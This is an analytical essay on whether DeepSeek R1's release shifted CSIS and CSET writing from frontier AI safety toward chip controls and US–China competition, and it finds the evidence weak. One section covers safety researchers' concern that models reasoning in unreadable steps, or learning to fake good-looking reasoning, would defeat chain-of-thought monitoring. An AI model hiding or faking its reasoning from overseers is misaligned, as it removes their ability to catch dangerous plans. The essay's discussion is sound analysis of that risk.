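Most of what CSIS and CSET writers published about DeepSeek concerned chips and China. That doesn't show that R1 reduced concern about catastrophic harm, because people who already studied those subjects would have written much the same things anyway. Showing that R1 strengthened competition framings requires evidence from before its release as well as after.

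A version of the claim that could turn out to be false is that, because of R1, people at the two centers gave competition with China more of their attention than they had in 2024, and frontier safety less. If this is true, one would expect the following:

- Authors who wrote about frontier risk in 2024 wrote less about it in 2025.
- The change began after R1 came out on January 20, 2025, and not before.
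- Authors dropped safety recommendations they had made earlier, or used the race as a reason to weaken safety rules.

The claim fails if competition already dominated these authors' work in 2024, if they kept up their safety work, or if something other than R1 explains the change better.

Competition can also become more prominent without displacing work on frontier safety. Suppose a center published 20 pieces on competition and 10 on frontier safety in 2024, then 40 and 10 in 2025. Safety's share would fall from a third to a fifth, even though the center published as much on it as before. If the 2025 figures were 25 and 5 instead, the center would have halved its safety output, which is a more serious change.

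### What the DeepSeek documents discussed

The table below rates how prominent four subjects are in seven of the twelve main documents. A subject is central if a main argument rests on it, and mentioned if it comes up only in passing. A recommendation counts under the subject it would act on, so a call to enforce the chip rules counts under chip controls even if its purpose is to protect the American lead.

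| Document | Chip controls | US–China lead | Misuse or product security | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atalan, CSIS commentary | Central, with recommendation | Central, with recommendation | Absent | Absent |
| Pearl, Brock and Kumar, CSIS commentary | Absent | Mentioned | Central, with recommendation | Absent |
| Allen, CSIS report | Central, with recommendation | Central | Absent | Absent |
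| Allen, House testimony | Central, with recommendation | Central | Absent | Absent |
| Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, CSIS study | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent |
| Dohmen, commission testimony | Central, with recommendation | Central, with recommendation | Absent | Absent |
| CSET newsletter, DeepSeek item | Central | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |

The other five documents have no rating. Goldman's article contains only the remarks by Toner that a reporter chose to use. CSET's summaries of the three op-eds and of Bansemer and Miller's report are too short to show what the authors left out.

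None of the seven publications discusses loss of control, and five don't discuss misuse or product security either. The omission is most surprising in Allen's CSIS report, because he wrote about AGI and even superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He treated both as prizes in a race that American companies would probably win. He quoted Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, but only on how quickly a rival could replicate o1. The word "jailbreak" appears only in a quotation from Dario Amodei about stopping rivals from copying a model's hidden reasoning.

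Dohmen came closest to discussing AI risk when she wrote that Washington had not convinced some of America's allies of the connection between chip controls and the risks AI poses. She didn't say which risks she meant.

The CSET newsletter drew three lessons from DeepSeek, about global AI development, export controls and demand for compute. The first ends with the question of whether leading developers still have enough reason to stay at the frontier if others can match them cheaply. But outside the DeepSeek item, the same issue announced new CSET reports on mandatory reporting of AI incidents and on methods for evaluating AI.

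Some of the ratings are debatable. Atalan recommended testing models for bias, and his study with Reynolds and Jensen is mostly about biased advice. If bias counted as a product-security problem, product security would be rated as mentioned in his commentary and central in the study, with a recommendation in both. Pearl, Brock and Kumar say little about who is ahead, but they draw a contrast with China throughout their CSIS commentary. They describe Western companies as concerned with "transparency, accountability, and long-term safety", and the Chinese approach as an effort to build competitive models as fast as possible.

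The ratings show what an author discussed but not which framing the author used. One way to tell is to imagine that a French company had released R1 with the same abilities and weaknesses. Very little of Allen's argument would still apply. Pearl, Brock and Kumar could still ask the government to test models for cybersecurity risks, but they would have no case for a ban under a law aimed at foreign adversaries. Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan would hardly have to change their recommendations, because they want governments to test any model that might advise officials. Their CSIS study therefore depends least on the competition framing, even though it emphasizes DeepSeek's Chinese origin.

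Seven documents are a small sample. Even if one in five documents of this kind discussed loss of control, about one in five random samples of seven would contain no such document. Allen's testimony also repeats much of his report, so the two hardly count as separate evidence, and one reader made all the ratings.

### The same authors before and after R1

Allen's work offers the best comparison. In July 2024 he interviewed Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up to test the most advanced models. In the transcript, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), he describes asking a language model to program a game that he had spent months learning to make years earlier. The model produced it at once. He worried that such models might "lower the barriers to entry" for people who wanted to carry out cyberattacks but lacked the skill.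 He also hoped that safety work would keep pace with AI's abilities.

Three months later, in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), he and a colleague, Georgia Adamson, made recommendations for a new network of safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union. They compared safety work to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster because they know they can stop. They thought the institutes could do for AI what government crash tests had done for cars. If customers cared about the results, companies would compete on safety and advertise that their models had passed.

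R1 was much like the model Allen had worried about in July, since it was good at programming and users could remove its safety training. Yet neither his March 2025 CSIS report nor his April House testimony mentions cyberattacks by R1's users, and he didn't ask what the safety institutes should do about a model like R1. A change of staff doesn't explain these omissions, because Adamson also helped with the research for the March report. The omissions are the strongest evidence from either center for the idea that R1 displaced safety.

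The comparison between the 2024 and 2025 documents is weaker evidence of a shift in Allen's attention than it appears, because the 2024 documents are about safety institutes and the 2025 ones are about DeepSeek and chips. He could have written about chips throughout 2024 and about safety throughout 2025 without changing this comparison. One would have to count everything he published in both years to see whether his attention had shifted.

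Before R1, his work on safety also dealt with competition. One reason he and Adamson gave in their CSIS paper for supporting the network was that it would extend American leadership. They wanted American officials to help shape Europe's rules for frontier models, since nearly all the companies affected would be American. CSIS's earlier *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* had focused more on what the institutes would do, such as testing new models before release.

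There may not have been much work on loss of control for R1 to displace. Allen and Adamson gave deepfakes and bioterrorism as examples of the dangers, and Kelly talked about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, all of which are forms of misuse. The 2024 paper comes closer when it says that safety lets people "pause, stop, or change course", but it says this to explain why the public would trust AI more.

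The other authors' records support the claim less. Dohmen studied competition with China both before and after R1. She cites three of her own publications from 2024, on Huawei's AI chips, the limits of the chip ban and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. After R1 she testified on chip controls and Chinese science, and later wrote with her colleague Owen Daniels about China's open models, according to CSET.

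In the weeks after R1 came out, Daniels also wrote with Mia Hoffmann and Mina Narayanan about whether the coming AI summit in Paris would produce a common approach to governing AI. The CSET newsletter lists their article just above the two op-eds on DeepSeek. Hoffmann also co-wrote CSET's October 2025 study of open models, which covers research on how models work internally. Neither piece is mainly about loss of control, but both show that R1 did not shift all of CSET's work to chips.

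Atalan moved from competition toward safety, the opposite of what the claim predicts. His first CSIS commentary on R1 was about the AI race and export controls. Later in 2025 he helped test the advice DeepSeek gives in a crisis, and that CSIS study mentions the misuse of open models. R1 probably didn't cause this shift, since his team was already testing other models and adding new ones as they came out.

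So only one author's published work fits the claim, and that comparison uses a few documents on different subjects. Later papers from either center on loss of control would be further evidence against displacement, but the records of these few authors can't show how many such papers there were.

### Commentators who drew a safety lesson

Some people outside the two centers did see R1 as a warning about loss of control. They were concerned about how DeepSeek had trained the model, and the same concern would have applied to an American model trained that way.

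Safety researchers can read a reasoning model's written steps for signs of dangerous plans. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers regardless of whether people could follow its reasoning, and the model mixed English and Chinese in its steps. DeepSeek also found that making a model keep to one language slightly lowered its performance. TIME reported in January 2025 that these results had alarmed some researchers. If models reason better when their steps needn't be readable, developers who want the best results might let them reason in ways that nobody can follow.

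TIME also described an experiment in which researchers at Meta had a model reason in strings of numbers instead of words. The model did better on some logic tests, but people could not read its reasoning. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI advises the US government, said both results showed that readability "imposes a tax" on performance. Sam Bowman, who leads safety research at Anthropic, feared that developers would give up one of their few ways to monitor advanced systems.

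In *On DeepSeek's r1*, thezvi pointed out that DeepSeek left the content of the model's reasoning unconstrained but did check that it stayed in one language. It is somewhat reassuring that DeepSeek accepted slightly worse performance to make R1 easier to read. Readable reasoning can still mislead, since a model's written steps may not be the real cause of its answer. Not judging the reasoning during training may even help, because a model is less likely to learn to fake good-looking steps if it isn't rewarded for them.

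Bowman's concern still matters, and it becomes more serious as competition increases, because a company may be less willing to accept a small loss in performance when a rival is close behind. A writer could therefore argue that the race makes loss of control more likely, but that argument appears in none of the seven CSIS and CSET documents.

Allen discussed visible reasoning only as a feature that customers enjoyed, in his House testimony, and as something that rivals could copy, in his CSIS report. Bowman saw it as a way to catch a model that was doing something dangerous. The competition and safety framings can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a lab should show its models' reasoning.

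Other safety specialists took a different lesson from R1. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #47* argued mainly that compute still mattered and that export controls therefore remained important. It also warned that nobody could trace the misuse of open-weight models like R1, whereas Google had closed the accounts of hackers who misused its Gemini models. It added that any plan for AI safety would have to account for China having very capable models.

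The newsletter did contain news related to loss of control, but that news was about OpenAI. The company's o3-mini was its first model to reach "Medium" risk for autonomy, meaning how well a model can act on its own. OpenAI had also released its research tool Deep Research without publishing a safety report, which appeared to break a voluntary commitment. The Center for AI Safety has no institutional reason to favor chips as a topic. If its writers also mostly discussed compute in covering R1, the same emphasis at CSIS and CSET is weak evidence that competition had displaced safety.

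The sociologist Tufekci drew nearly the opposite conclusion to Bowman's. In *The dangerous AI nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for*, she argued that DeepSeek had shown America's approach to AI safety and regulation to be "largely nonsense". Her argument also concerned safety, but it gave no reason to expand the existing safety programs.

At the end of January, Wheeler (2025), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, predicted that some people would use DeepSeek as a reason for "eliminating domestic oversight" of the big technology companies. Politicians or lobbyists may have done so, but none of the seven documents from CSIS and CSET did. Atalan asked for tax credits and investment, not for fewer safety rules. Pearl, Brock and Kumar wanted federal standards to replace the states' separate rules, but their CSIS commentary also criticizes Trump for abandoning other kinds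 of oversight.

### Other explanations for the focus on competition

Dohmen's and Allen's jobs explain much of their focus on competition. Dohmen described her field as US–China technology competition, export controls and the semiconductor supply chain. She spoke on a panel about that competition, at a hearing subtitled "Who is Winning?", so nobody would have expected her to discuss loss of control. Allen was freer to choose his subject, but he had unpublished information about Huawei's chip production, and in his CSIS report he advises readers to pay special attention to it. With that information, he would probably have written about chips whatever he thought about safety.

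This explanation accounts less well for Allen's omission of misuse. He had discussed AI and cyberattacks in public only eight months earlier, so the subject was within his field. He could have added a page on it to a report that already covered 21 points.

Allen's recommendations of October 2024 had also lost much of their audience in Washington before he published his report on DeepSeek. Soon after taking office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to the CSET newsletter, agencies had already completed most of the work the order assigned. But the repeal ended a requirement that developers of especially powerful models tell the government about their training and the results of their safety tests. By late February, Kelly had left the AI Safety Institute, its parent agency was preparing to fire almost 500 people, and the institute faced possible cuts.

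Pearl, Brock and Kumar say openly that politics under the new administration limited what they asked for. In their CSIS commentary, they call it "highly unlikely" that the White House would fully reverse course on AI safety, so they propose only a narrow government role in testing. They regret that the White House was giving up work on privacy and discrimination. R1, by contrast, gave them an argument for making a safety proposal at all.

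R1 may have protected some government testing in the same way. The administration renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, and CAISI later published several reports on Chinese models, including one in September on R1 and other DeepSeek models. An administration with little interest in AI safety could still support tests that showed the weaknesses of a rival's products. The danger is that testers then pay less attention to American models, even though the most capable systems are American.

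Other governments' priorities had also changed. The first two global AI summits, in Britain and South Korea, had been about managing risks, but the one in Paris, three weeks after R1's release, was mostly about economic growth. The CSET newsletter covered the Paris summit under the heading "Safety Is Out and Competition Is In". Vice President J.D. Vance promised light regulation, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI.

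R1 may have influenced the speeches at the AI Action Summit, but it can't have set the theme. Allen and Adamson's CSIS paper used that name in October 2024, months before R1 was released. The first summit had been called the AI Safety Summit, so the new name suggests that the organizers had already chosen a broader subject.

Talk of a race to AGI also predated R1. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, where Dohmen later testified, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. TIME reported that DeepSeek announced its first reasoning model the following day. The same article reported that even at the first meeting of the safety institutes' network, Senator Chuck Schumer warned in a recorded message against letting the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road".

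Finally, R1 may have given people little new reason to think that AI was close to escaping human control, because it was about as capable as o1, which OpenAI had already released. It was much more informative about how far behind China was and how freely such capabilities could spread. The researchers in TIME did find a warning in R1's training, but it was in a technical detail that policy analysts could easily overlook.

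R1 clearly led people at both centers to write more about competition, since several of these documents exist only because of it. The evidence that R1 also led them to write less about frontier safety is weak. It is mainly Allen's silence about it, which the change of government explains at least as well as R1 does.

Because R1 was released on inauguration day, its effect on Washington research centers is hard to separate from that of the new administration. Research centers in other countries would offer a better test. British analysts read the same news about DeepSeek, but their government had not changed. If those who worked on frontier safety in 2024 also turned to chips and China in early 2025, R1 would be the more likely cause, whereas a shift only among Americans would point to the new administration.
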